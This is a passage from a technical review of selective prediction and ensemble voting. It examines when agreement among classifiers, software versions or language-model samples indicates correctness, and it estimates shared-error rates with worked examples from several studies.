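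A more reliable approach is to search for a rule that fits the training data but labels the new input differently. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the input to the training data, first with a positive label and then with a negative one, and test each time whether a linear boundary still separates the two classes. If both tests succeed, two rules that fit the data give the input different labels, so the system abstains. These tests cover infinitely many rules without training more ensemble members.

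El-Yaniv and Wiener adapt the idea to noisy data. They force the classifier to give an input the opposite label, refit it, and measure how much its training error rises. A large rise means that the data strongly support the original answer. Exact refitting is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with support vector machines. They compared their score with the usual score, distance from the decision boundary, on six medical datasets with 100 training examples each. Theirs did better on five, and the two were indistinguishable on the sixth. On Pima, a diabetes dataset, rejecting inputs by the usual score never brought the error below 8%, however many were rejected, while using their score brought it to zero. Their method requires a refit for every input, which was already slow for these small classifiers and would be prohibitively slow for a large language model.

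### Agreement among all smooth classifiers

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) avoids the refitting by calculating bounds that hold for a whole class of classifiers at once. The method removes the last stage of a trained image network, so that each image becomes a point in a space where similar images should lie close together. The hypothesis class consists of possible last stages, which turn these points into labels.

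The main assumption is that the last stage is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes at no more than a fixed rate as its input moves. A class's margin is its score minus the highest score of any other class, so the class with a positive margin wins. If a labelled image of a cat has a cat margin of at least 2, and margins change by at most 4 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 0.3 from that image the cat margin is at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, and every other class has a margin of at most −0.8. Every last stage that meets these constraints must therefore answer "cat". At a distance of 0.6, the bounds are −0.4 and 0.4, which do not determine the class, so the system abstains unless the bounds from another labelled image do.

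The method could certify agreement on up to 81% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using labels for 200 of them. The percentage depends heavily on which images get labels. It was 75% when Khosravani chose them at random, and 30% when he chose each new image to be as far as possible from those already labelled.

These percentages measure agreement, and Khosravani says that correctness needs further assumptions, such as well-separated classes in the network's internal space. If the network places a photograph of a dog right next to the labelled cat in that space, every permitted last stage will call it a cat. El-Yaniv and Wiener's proof works because the version space contains the true rule, whereas Khosravani's construction ensures only that the version space contains the trained classifier.

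More labels can also reduce coverage here, which cannot happen with the consistent selective strategy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, certified coverage fell from 78% to 61% as the labelled share rose from 0.5% to 5% under one way of choosing images. Each new set of labels requires retraining the last stage, which changes the margins and the rate limit, and therefore the hypothesis class.

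### A stable answer can be wrong

Some ensemble methods come with guarantees that don't cover correctness. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* addresses the problem that a model's prediction for a particular loan applicant or patient may change when a developer retrains the model with a new random seed. The target is the prediction that the training procedure would produce most often over all possible seeds.

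The ensemble counts the votes for its two most popular answers and tests whether the lead could plausibly come from tossing a fair coin. It answers if the test's *p*-value is at most a limit α and abstains otherwise. For any input, the probability that the ensemble answers *and* differs from the training procedure's most common prediction is then at most α. The paper notes that this prediction need not be the true label, since a training procedure can repeatedly produce models that make the same mistake.

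The usual limit of α = 0.05 rules out small ensembles. With five members, even a unanimous vote has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the ensemble abstains on every input. With ten members, the ensemble answers if at least nine agree.

In a German credit dataset, 57% of test inputs received conflicting predictions from at least one pair of single models trained with different seeds. Selective ensembles of ten or more members worked as designed, and no two gave conflicting answers on any input in seven datasets. But on a dataset of doses for warfarin, a blood thinner, ensembles of twenty answered 97% of inputs and were wrong on about 31% of those, about the same error rate as without abstention. Abstention removed nearly all the variation between seeds but almost none of the error, because most of the mistakes occurred with nearly every seed.

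### Safe deferral in a cascade

The word "safe" in work on cascades needs similar care. Kolawole and colleagues call a cascade's deferral rule safe if there is a threshold θ for the small models' score, such as their vote share, with

P(score ≥ θ and the answer is wrong) ≤ ε

for some small ε. This is a definition, and they say themselves that a rule satisfying it need not exist for a given ensemble.

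When the score is a vote share, every threshold that accepts anything also accepts the shared errors, so the probability on the left is at least the shared-error rate, *u*. A useful safe rule therefore exists only if *u* ≤ ε. Liu's panel had a shared-error rate of 3% on GPQA, so the cascade would have to defer every question there to be safe at ε = 0.01.

A safe rule guarantees that the cascade's error rate is at most ε higher than the larger model's. Mistakes on accepted inputs add at most ε, and the larger model makes no more errors on the deferred inputs than it makes on all inputs. If the larger model is wrong on 20% of inputs and ε is 0.01, the cascade is wrong on at most 21%.

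That is a sensible target for someone replacing an expensive model with a cheaper system. But if the small models answer only 5% of inputs, an ε of 0.01 allows one in five of those answers to be wrong. Kolawole and colleagues found thresholds that worked well in their experiments, with the small models answering up to 90% of inputs on ImageNet, a large image benchmark. Determining whether a threshold is safe for a new task requires labelled examples and a statistical bound.

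### When wrong answers are scattered

Agreement can also be evidence of correctness when a model's wrong answers are scattered over many alternatives, because no single wrong answer can then collect many votes. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (August 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban turned this idea into a threshold. They drew each chart in a set in eight styles, varying features such as colours, fonts and plotting software, and asked a model the same question about every version. A program generated the charts from known data, so the right answers were known exactly.

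Treat each run as a random draw from the model's possible answers. Let *p* be the probability of the right answer and β the probability of the most common wrong one. The wrong answers have a total probability of 1 − *p*. Khanbayov and Kurban say that the errors are diffuse at level *L* if the most common wrong answer has at most a fraction 1/*L* of that total:

β ≤ (1 − *p*) / *L*.

If the model's most common answer is wrong, its probability is β, which is at most (1 − *p*)/*L* and so at most 1/*L*. An answer with a probability above 1/*L* must therefore be right. If the errors are spread evenly over two wrong answers, *L* is 2 and any answer with a probability above one half is right. If the errors all fall on one wrong answer, *L* is 1, so the threshold is 1 and no amount of agreement can guarantee that the answer is right.

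A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *L* is always 1 and the result never helps. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so *L* can be at most 3. The result is more promising for open questions with many possible answers, if the model's errors are not concentrated on a particular wrong answer.

Measuring *L* requires knowing which answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban propose to measure it on data with an answer key and then apply the threshold to data without one. For this to be a guarantee, the chosen *L* must hold for every question in the new data, and an average is not enough. In their own tests of three models, *L* was exactly 1 on 27–31% of the questions where the most common answer was wrong. They report a typical threshold of about 0.7, calculated from the median *L*, but a wrong answer can exceed it on any question whose errors are more concentrated than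 the median. (The paper's section on limitations still describes *L* as unmeasured, although an appendix gives these figures.)

The threshold also applies to the true probability of an answer, which a few runs estimate poorly. The observed share of the leading answer is too high on average, because an answer is more likely to lead when chance has inflated its share. For a model with four possible answers of probability 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that the leading share is too high by 0.17 on average with two runs and by 0.04 with eight. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that an answer has a high probability. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.7 will appear in all eight runs about 6% of the time.

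*L* is specific to a model and can change when the model changes. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of their models on its own majority answers, without an answer key. On chart types left out of the training, the model's answers agreed with each other more in all five runs, and the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. A threshold calculated before such training could accept many more wrong answers after it.

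## Estimating the rate of unanimous mistakes

Few ensembles meet the conditions for a guarantee, so most operators have to estimate how often all the members will make the same mistake. The simplest estimate assumes that members err independently, so the chance that they all err on an input is the product of their error rates. Three members that are each wrong on 10% of inputs would all be wrong on one input in a thousand, and six such members on one in a million.

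On questions with many possible answers, the shared-error rate *u* would be lower still, because members can all be wrong in different ways. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so there *u* equals the product. With *M* members that each have an error rate *e*, the error rate of the unanimous answers would be

*u*/*c* = *e*^*M* / (*e*^*M* + (1 − *e*)^*M*).

For the three members above, this estimate is about 0.14%. If each member is right more often than not, every added member lowers the estimate further, so an operator could reach any target error rate above zero by adding enough members. Software engineers tested the assumption behind this estimate forty years ago and found that it did not hold.

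### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions on each input and takes a vote. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it now that language models write programs cheaply.

Some early systems ran only two versions of a program and stopped when they disagreed, much as an ensemble abstains. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and if their outputs differed by enough, the system disconnected and the crew had to use backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. Testers also ran two versions on many cases and counted an output as right whenever both produced it, which saved them from working out the answers by hand. All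 these uses depend on the versions rarely failing in the same way.

These examples come from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat that called for launching an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

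Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But on some tests, eight programs failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1% of the million tests, which is more than any of them did, the expected number of tests with eight failures would be about 0.0002. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for the problem they studied, independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted by Ganssle, editor of the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*).

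They had expected something like this, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The experiment counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test with different outputs. The results show that the programs failed together much more often than the product of their error rates implies, but not how often they produced the same wrong outputs.

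### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, trace the excess to differences in difficulty between inputs. Imagine everyone who might have written a program to a given specification, and let *d*(*x*) be the share of them whose program fails on input *x*. If we pick two of these programmers at random, both programs fail on *x* with probability *d*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, which the symbol E denotes, gives

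P(both fail) = E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*).

The first term is the estimate that assumes independence, since E[*d*] is the average error rate. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. The programs fail independently only in that case.

Suppose half of all programs fail on a difficult 2% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average error rate is 1%, so if programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as many. Five programs all fail on about 0.06% of inputs, whereas independence would give one in ten billion.

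For any number of members, a standard result called Jensen's inequality gives

E[*d*^*M*] ≥ (E[*d*])^*M*.

The product of the error rates is thus the lowest possible value for members drawn at random from one population, and any variation in difficulty makes the truth worse. (Members from different populations can do better than the product if each is strong where the other is weak.)

Eckhardt and Lee stress that independence in their model refers only to how we select the programs. Keeping programmers apart makes the selection independent, but some inputs can still be harder than others. The same applies to an ensemble of language models, where *d*(*x*) is the chance that a randomly chosen model or run gets question *x* wrong.

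### Why adding members can help and then harm

A simple model with two kinds of question shows how this affects unanimous answers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) considers agents that vote on yes-or-no questions and sometimes all rely on the same flawed evidence, such as a misleading document from a search. The evidence is flawed on 10% of questions, and each agent errs on these with probability 0.9. On the other 90%, each agent errs with probability 0.2. Within each kind of question, agents err independently.

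The paper does the calculation for nine members. The table extends it to other ensemble sizes. The last column gives the error rate of a majority vote on all questions, with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Members | Coverage if the system demands unanimity | Shared-error rate (*u*) | Error rate of unanimous answers (*u*/*c*) | Majority vote, no abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
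| 3 | 54.1% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 5.9% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| 9 | 16.0% | 3.9% | 24.3% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 54.0% | 10.1% |

Three members do better than one because they rarely make the same chance mistake. A single member makes two thirds of its errors on ordinary questions, but all three err on an ordinary question only 0.8% of the time. Over 90% of their shared errors therefore come from questions with flawed evidence.

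After that, adding members raises the error rate among unanimous answers. The shared-error rate falls all the way down the table, but coverage falls faster. When the existing members are unanimously wrong because of flawed evidence, a new member agrees with them 90% of the time. When they are unanimously right on an ordinary question, it agrees only 80% of the time. Each addition therefore removes about a tenth of the remaining shared errors but a fifth of the remaining right answers, so the ratio of wrong to right answers grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

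Requiring unanimity lowers the error rate from 19.1% to 14.8% in a three-member ensemble but raises it from 11.8% to 24.3% in a nine-member one. This reversal never occurred on the seven benchmarks in Liu's study.

Krishnamaneni assumed these error rates rather than measuring them. In this model, adding members eventually does harm only if flawed evidence misleads members more reliably than ordinary evidence leads them to the right answer. If members were right on 99% of ordinary questions, flawed evidence would have to mislead them more than 99% of the time. That seems unlikely for a varied set of models, but less so for repeated runs of one model that has learned a false fact.

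### The limit for majority voting

The last column of the table levels off at 10%, the share of questions with flawed evidence. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general rule. Suppose that circumstances the members share determine how likely each is to be right, and that beyond this they err independently. As the number of members grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability that the shared circumstances push each member's accuracy below one half. (The proof sets aside cases where accuracy is exactly one half.)

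By the law of large numbers, the share of wrong votes on an input settles at *d*, the probability that a member gets that input wrong, as the ensemble grows. With enough members, the majority is wrong on every input where *d* is above one half and right on every input where it is below. Hansen and Salamon proved the second case in 1990. Opitz and Maclin (1999) restate their result in *Popular Ensemble Methods*. If members err independently and less than half the time on an input, their combined error on it can fall to zero as more members are added. Opitz and Maclin add that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

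In a very large ensemble, all members agree only on inputs where each member's chance of giving a particular answer is close to the highest it reaches on any input. In the two-state model, a member's highest chance of being wrong is 0.9 and its highest chance of being right is 0.8, so with enough members almost every unanimous answer is wrong.

Unanimous answers can also be wrong much less often than majority answers. If flawed evidence raised each member's error rate only to 0.7, it would still mislead most members, so the majority's error rate would still approach 10% as the ensemble grew. But requiring unanimity would now remove a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. With nine members, the majority would be wrong on 10.8% of all questions, while only 3.2% of unanimous answers would be wrong. With twenty members, the error rate among unanimous answers would fall to 0.8%.

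As an ensemble grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the fraction of questions with flawed evidence. That fraction only affects unanimous answers by changing how many members it takes before they are wrong more often than right. If one question in a thousand had flawed evidence, with the original error rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a majority vote would approach an error rate of 0.1%, and unanimous answers would be wrong more often than right from 59 members on. With 59 members, however, the ensemble would agree on only about one question in 250,000.

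Aksu also converts correlation into an effective number of members. Error correlation measures how strongly two members' errors coincide, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for members that always err together. With *n* members and a correlation of γ, the effective number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ), which cannot exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand members varies about as much as that of ten independent ones.

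The effective number of independent members describes how steady the vote share is, but it is a poor guide to unanimous mistakes. In the two-state model, the correlation is 0.22, so nine members count as 3.2 independent ones and twenty count as 3.8. Going from nine to twenty members therefore changes this measure little, but it more than doubles the error rate of unanimous answers.

### A formula for the shared-error rate

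Real questions do not come in just two levels of difficulty. Liu lets difficulty vary continuously and assumes that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two measurements determine the curve: the members' average accuracy, *a*, and their average error correlation, ρ. A third number, *s*, is the chance that a member that errs gives the most common wrong answer to that question. The formula is

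*u* = *s*^*M* × E[*d*^*M*],

where E[*d*^*M*], the chance that all *M* members err, is the product of the fractions

((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1, with *k* = 1/ρ − 1.

For four members with an accuracy of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.47, Liu's average for models from different families, *k* is 1.128. The first fraction, 0.100, is the chance that the first member errs. The others are the chances that the next member errs when all the earlier ones have, which are 0.523 for the second member, 0.676 for the third and 0.754 for the fourth. The chance rises because each mistake is a sign that the question is hard.

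The product of the fractions is 0.027, so all four members err on 2.7% of questions. If their errors were independent, all four would err on 0.01%. If *s* is 0.8, all four give the common wrong answer on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the questions they all get wrong, so the shared-error rate is 1.1%.

This result depends on the assumption of a Beta distribution. Suppose members never err on 81% of questions and each errs 52% of the time on the other 19%. Their accuracy is 0.9 and their correlation is 0.47, as before, but all four err on only 1.4% of questions. Now suppose all members always err on the same 5% of questions and each errs about 5% of the time on the rest. Accuracy and correlation are unchanged, but all four err on 5.0% of questions. The same two measurements are therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than three. Eckhardt and Lee raised a similar objection to an earlier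 model in 1985, questioning whether one correlation coefficient could describe how failures coincide.

### How well the formula fits

Liu measured accuracy, correlation and the concentration of wrong answers on seven benchmarks and compared the predicted shared-error rates with the real ones. He tested the formula above and a refined version, which allows several common wrong answers to each question, with shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and replaces *s*^*M* with the sum of their *M*-th powers.

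| Benchmark | Measured *u* | Formula with one common wrong answer | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Average absolute error | | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |

The paper emphasises the refined version's average error of 0.9 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement over the first version comes from MMLU-Pro. On the other six benchmarks, where the measured rates average only 1.5%, both versions are off by about 0.9 points on average. On OlympiadBench, the first version predicted one eighth of the shared errors that occurred.

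Liu's explanation for MMLU-Pro, that several wrong options compete on each question, cannot account for the lower prediction. Adding other common wrong answers can only raise the sum if the leading one keeps its share. For the prediction to fall from 41.1% to 15.5%, the refined version must also use a smaller share for the leading wrong answer. Its profile gives that answer a share of 0.75, while the first version's prediction implies about 0.96. Much of the apparent success therefore depends on how Liu measured concentration.

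He defines *s* as the fraction of wrong answers that fall in the most common wrong group. If only one member errs on a question, that member's answer is automatically the most common wrong one, even if no other model would ever give it. Such cases raise *s*, especially on easy benchmarks, where members often err alone.

Both versions also apply the same concentration to every question in a benchmark. Variation in concentration has the same effect as variation in difficulty. If *s* is 0.5 on every question, four erring members all give the common wrong answer 6% of the time. If *s* is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, its average is still 0.5, but they all give that answer 33% of the time. Khanbayov and Kurban's chart questions suggest that real variation is large, since errors fell on a single wrong answer for some questions and were scattered for others. Such variation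 could explain the low predictions for OlympiadBench, though Liu did not test this.

Small samples make some of these comparisons uninformative. Liu says that the measured shared-error rates all fall within the formula's 90% intervals. For AIME 2024 the interval runs from 0.7% to 1.7%, and for AIME 2025 from 1.1% to 2.4%, so the measured value of zero lies outside both. But with 30 problems in each set, a true rate of 1.6% would produce no shared errors at all about 60% of the time, so these zeros hardly count against the formula. (The paper is also inconsistent about MATH-500. Its main results imply two shared errors there, while an appendix reports none in 530 mathematics problems.)

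Liu ran two further tests of whether the formula carries over to new cases. He first applied it to a second panel with stronger members, including Claude Opus 4.8, after measuring that panel's accuracy, correlation and concentration. The predicted shared-error rates were off by 1.4 points on average across six benchmarks. He also predicted results for each benchmark using the concentration of wrong answers on the other six. The prediction errors stayed small, but this second test covered only the accuracy of the majority answer, so it does not show that predictions of *u* would transfer equally well.

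To measure accuracy, correlation and concentration, an operator needs labelled questions that every member has answered, and can then count the shared errors directly. The formula is more useful for forecasting the effect of extra members, or when the sample is too small to contain a shared error. In both cases the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

### Doubts about the grading

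The low scores on two benchmarks raise a more basic problem. The panel's majority answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA and 45.8% of MMLU-Pro, although the same four models scored 95.6% on MATH-500 and 70% on AIME 2024, which are also difficult.

Liu also drew twelve answers to each question from one of the members, Qwen3-235B. On MMLU-Pro, at least one of the twelve was right for only 48.9% of questions. Twelve random guesses among the ten options would include the right one for 72% of questions. A model can do worse than chance by repeating the same wrong answer, so the comparison does not prove that the grading failed. But if the grading was correct, Qwen3-235B got all twelve answers wrong on about half the questions in a general knowledge test, which seems unlikely.

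The evidence on GPQA is more direct. Liu says the grader compared the letters of the chosen options, but one of the shared errors he quotes is an answer of 1,900 kJ/mol where the key has 11.44 kJ/g, which he describes as the same quantity in different units. Comparing letters could not produce this mismatch, or the two grading mistakes he found among the six shared errors, where right answers were worded differently from the key. The models seem to have answered at least some of these questions without seeing the options, and the grader seems to have compared their text with the key. That would make the test harder and cause the grader to reject some right answers.

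Grading faults are hard to distinguish from a weakness the members share. Suppose four members err independently on 10% of questions, but the grader also rejects every answer on 5% of questions because of how the key is written. The measured error correlation between members would be 0.31, although they have no weakness in common. All four would be marked wrong on 5% of questions, when the true figure is 0.01%. If their rejected answers to a question match, it also counts as a shared error.

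The accuracy and correlation that go into the formula contain the same grading faults as the data, so a good fit between the two would not reveal those faults. Liu's results for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of how often strong models share mistakes. The mathematics results are more credible because a program can check whether two expressions are equal. The measured rates for mathematics range from zero to 4%.

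### False-consensus lift

A simpler approach compares the observed rate of unanimous mistakes with the rate that independence implies. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) does this for panels of language models that judge whether claims are true. It defines false-consensus lift as the share of false claims that every judge accepts, divided by the product of the judges' individual rates of accepting false claims. A lift of 1 is what independent errors would produce, and a lift of 3 means that false consensus is three times as common as that.

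Zhou and Lin's main panel had three fairly small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B), which were given each claim without reference material. They started with true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made them false by changing a number, a named entity or some other attribute. They calculated lift only on the altered claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, recognised as false. This removes some of the claims that were too hard for any judge, which would otherwise raise the lift. The expected rates and whole-number counts below are calculated from their figures.

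| What they changed | False claims | Accepted by all three judges | Expected under independence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 34 (15.9%) | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Entity | 286 | 9 (3.1%) | 0.17% | 18.13 |
| Attribute | 296 | 1 (0.3%) | 0.006% | 54.55 |

To see whether chance could explain these values, Zhou and Lin shuffled each judge's mistakes among the claims 3,000 times. This keeps every judge's error rate the same but breaks any connection between the judges' mistakes. False consensus was as frequent as observed in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand for numbers and entities, and in about one in fifty for attributes.

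An operator who wants to know how many false claims will get through needs the rate at which the panel unanimously accepts them, because a higher lift doesn't always mean a higher rate. The panel was five times as likely to accept a false number unanimously as a false entity, but the lift for numbers was much lower. The largest lift in the table is also based on a single claim.

The lifts for numbers and entities differ so much mainly because the judges' error rates differ. The error correlation, measured on the same claims as the lift, was almost identical, at 0.386 for numbers and 0.393 for entities. If three equally accurate judges each accept 37% of false claims, the lift cannot exceed about 7, because even judges that always erred together would accept only 37% unanimously. If each accepts 12%, the lift can reach about 70. The expected values in the table imply individual rates of roughly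 37% and 12%.

The same figures also provide a check of Liu's formula on data he did not use. A judge can make only one mistake on a false claim, accepting it, so *s* is 1 and the difficulty of measuring concentration does not arise. Assuming the three judges are equally accurate, the formula predicts false consensus on 16.4% of the altered numbers and about 3.5% of the altered entities. The measured rates were 15.9% and 3.1%. Two comparisons are not much evidence, but they suggest that the Beta distribution can describe difficulty reasonably well, and that the formula's larger errors may come from how it treats wrong answers.

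False consensus also varies with the kind of claim. In repeated samples, the same three judges had an average lift of 5.6 on false scientific claims and 24 on false claims written by the people who built FEVER, though the second figure varied widely between samples. On self-contradictory claims, the lift was zero in nine of ten samples and undefined in the tenth. Zhou and Lin warn that a measurement on one kind of claim may not apply to another. When they gradually replaced the self-contradictory claims with claims containing altered numbers, the panel's majority came to accept 43% of the false claims, although the original sample had shown no sign of risk.

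## Choosing the members of the ensemble

The previous section's estimates treated an ensemble's members as fixed, but an operator can often choose them. The choice matters because disagreement can reveal a mistake only when the members don't all make the same one. Repeated runs of a single model have nearly everything in common, while models from separate companies may share little more than some of their training data.

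### Repeated samples of one model

Wang and colleagues measured how often repeated samples of one model agree on a wrong answer, using four sets of medical questions. The table shows the first vote among eight samples from Qwen3-8B, taken before the system retrieves any documents. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Benchmark | Unanimous coverage (*c*) | Wrong among unanimous answers (*u*/*c*) | Shared errors among all questions (*u*) |
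|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 22.9% |

On the expert-level questions in MedXpertQA, the system did little better than guessing, yet its samples still agreed on 29% of them. Compared with MedQA, the agreement rate halved, but the error rate among unanimous answers rose almost sixfold. An operator who monitors only how often the samples agree would badly underestimate how much this error rate rises when the questions get harder.

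Changing the model reduced the error on unanimous answers more than any change to the vote could have. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is the same size as Qwen3-8B but trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous answers to MedQA, less than half of Qwen3-8B's rate.

Agreement among samples from a more capable model is not always better evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs that 53 people submitted for a graduate computer science assignment. The runs used 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, of which nano is the smallest. In the table of GPQA results, "high agreement" means that at least 40 of the 50 samples gave the same answer.

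| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Questions with high agreement | Majority wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For the full-size GPT-4.1, filtering on agreement discarded about a quarter of the questions and lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The model's answers agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but they were not correct more often. Ding suggests, but did not test, that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct.

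Telling mini to reason step by step had a clearer benefit. The error rate on the questions the ensemble agreed on fell from 39% to 28%. Coverage stayed at 59%, so the drop does not come from answering fewer questions. It is also larger than the drop in the overall error rate, from 48% to 42%.

These data have some weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore reran the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%, although both were right on 48%. A small test of newer models found the same pattern. With ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. (Opus answered only 58%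 of all the questions correctly, which is low for such a recent model on GPQA, so the absolute rates deserve less weight than the comparison.)

#### Why more samples do not fix this

One possible explanation for agreement on a wrong answer is that the probability of giving that answer varies by question. A model might give a particular wrong answer 95% of the time on one question and 20% on another, with each sample drawn independently. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each run of 50 samples, they estimated the probabilities from other runs on the same question and used them to simulate independent draws. They then compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in runs where the majority answer was wrong.

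The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, the mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues also ran five models with publicly available weights under one fixed procedure, and there it reproduced practically all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The shortfall on AIME may come from the participants' differing prompts, because letting the odds vary between runs more than closed the gap. (GPT-4.1 and the other models differ in both the model and the way the samples were collected, so the data cannot settle which of these matters.)

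If this explanation is right, extra samples give a more precise estimate of a model's preference for a wrong answer but cannot change that preference. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, eight samples will all give that answer about 66% of the time, and twenty will do so about 36% of the time. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, and the rule used about 20 samples per question on average, with the same majority error rate as the full 50.

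A larger version of the same model does not necessarily help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises results from Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen samples per question. They called an error self-consistent if all the samples were wrong and had the same meaning as the model's default answer. The number of such errors stayed the same or grew as models got larger. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of answers varies in meaning, scored 0.46 at detecting self-consistent errors and 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples, where 0.5 is chance.

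#### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To see how this affects errors, Althoubi used two sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Switching it doesn't change the weights, so a difference between the two settings cannot come from the model's size or training data.

The study measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, this chance is

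the sum over wrong answers *a* of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15. The chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47.

Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA and from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500. The typical increase was 0.13. Because reasoning also makes the model more accurate, the model makes mistakes on different problems in the two settings. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in each setting. The increase appeared in nine comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems to test.

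Reasoning makes mistakes rarer but more alike. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. This leaves fewer chances for a shared error, but more of the remaining mistakes will pass a unanimity rule because they are more similar. Ding's comparison suggests that the added accuracy can outweigh the lost variety, since step-by-step reasoning made high-agreement answers more reliable. But that test used a much simpler form of reasoning, so an operator who turns reasoning on should measure the error rate of unanimous answers again.

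### The same question in a different order

Reordering the answer options can expose mistakes that a model would repeat on identical prompts. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of them for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D less than a quarter of the time whatever it contained, so some of their agreement came from the position of the answer.

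*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* compares reordering with plain repetition on 1,700 questions about law and graduate-level subjects. Each model answered every question eight times in the original order, and also in eight different orders: the original, its reverse and six random ones. The table shows results for the two versions of Jev and for AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, one of several attempts by other developers to reproduce Jev's behaviour.

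| Model | Eight identical prompts: coverage / wrong | Eight orderings: coverage / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, two versions | 84–85% / 45–46% | 58–59% / 37–38% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | 100% / 52% | 64% / 42% |

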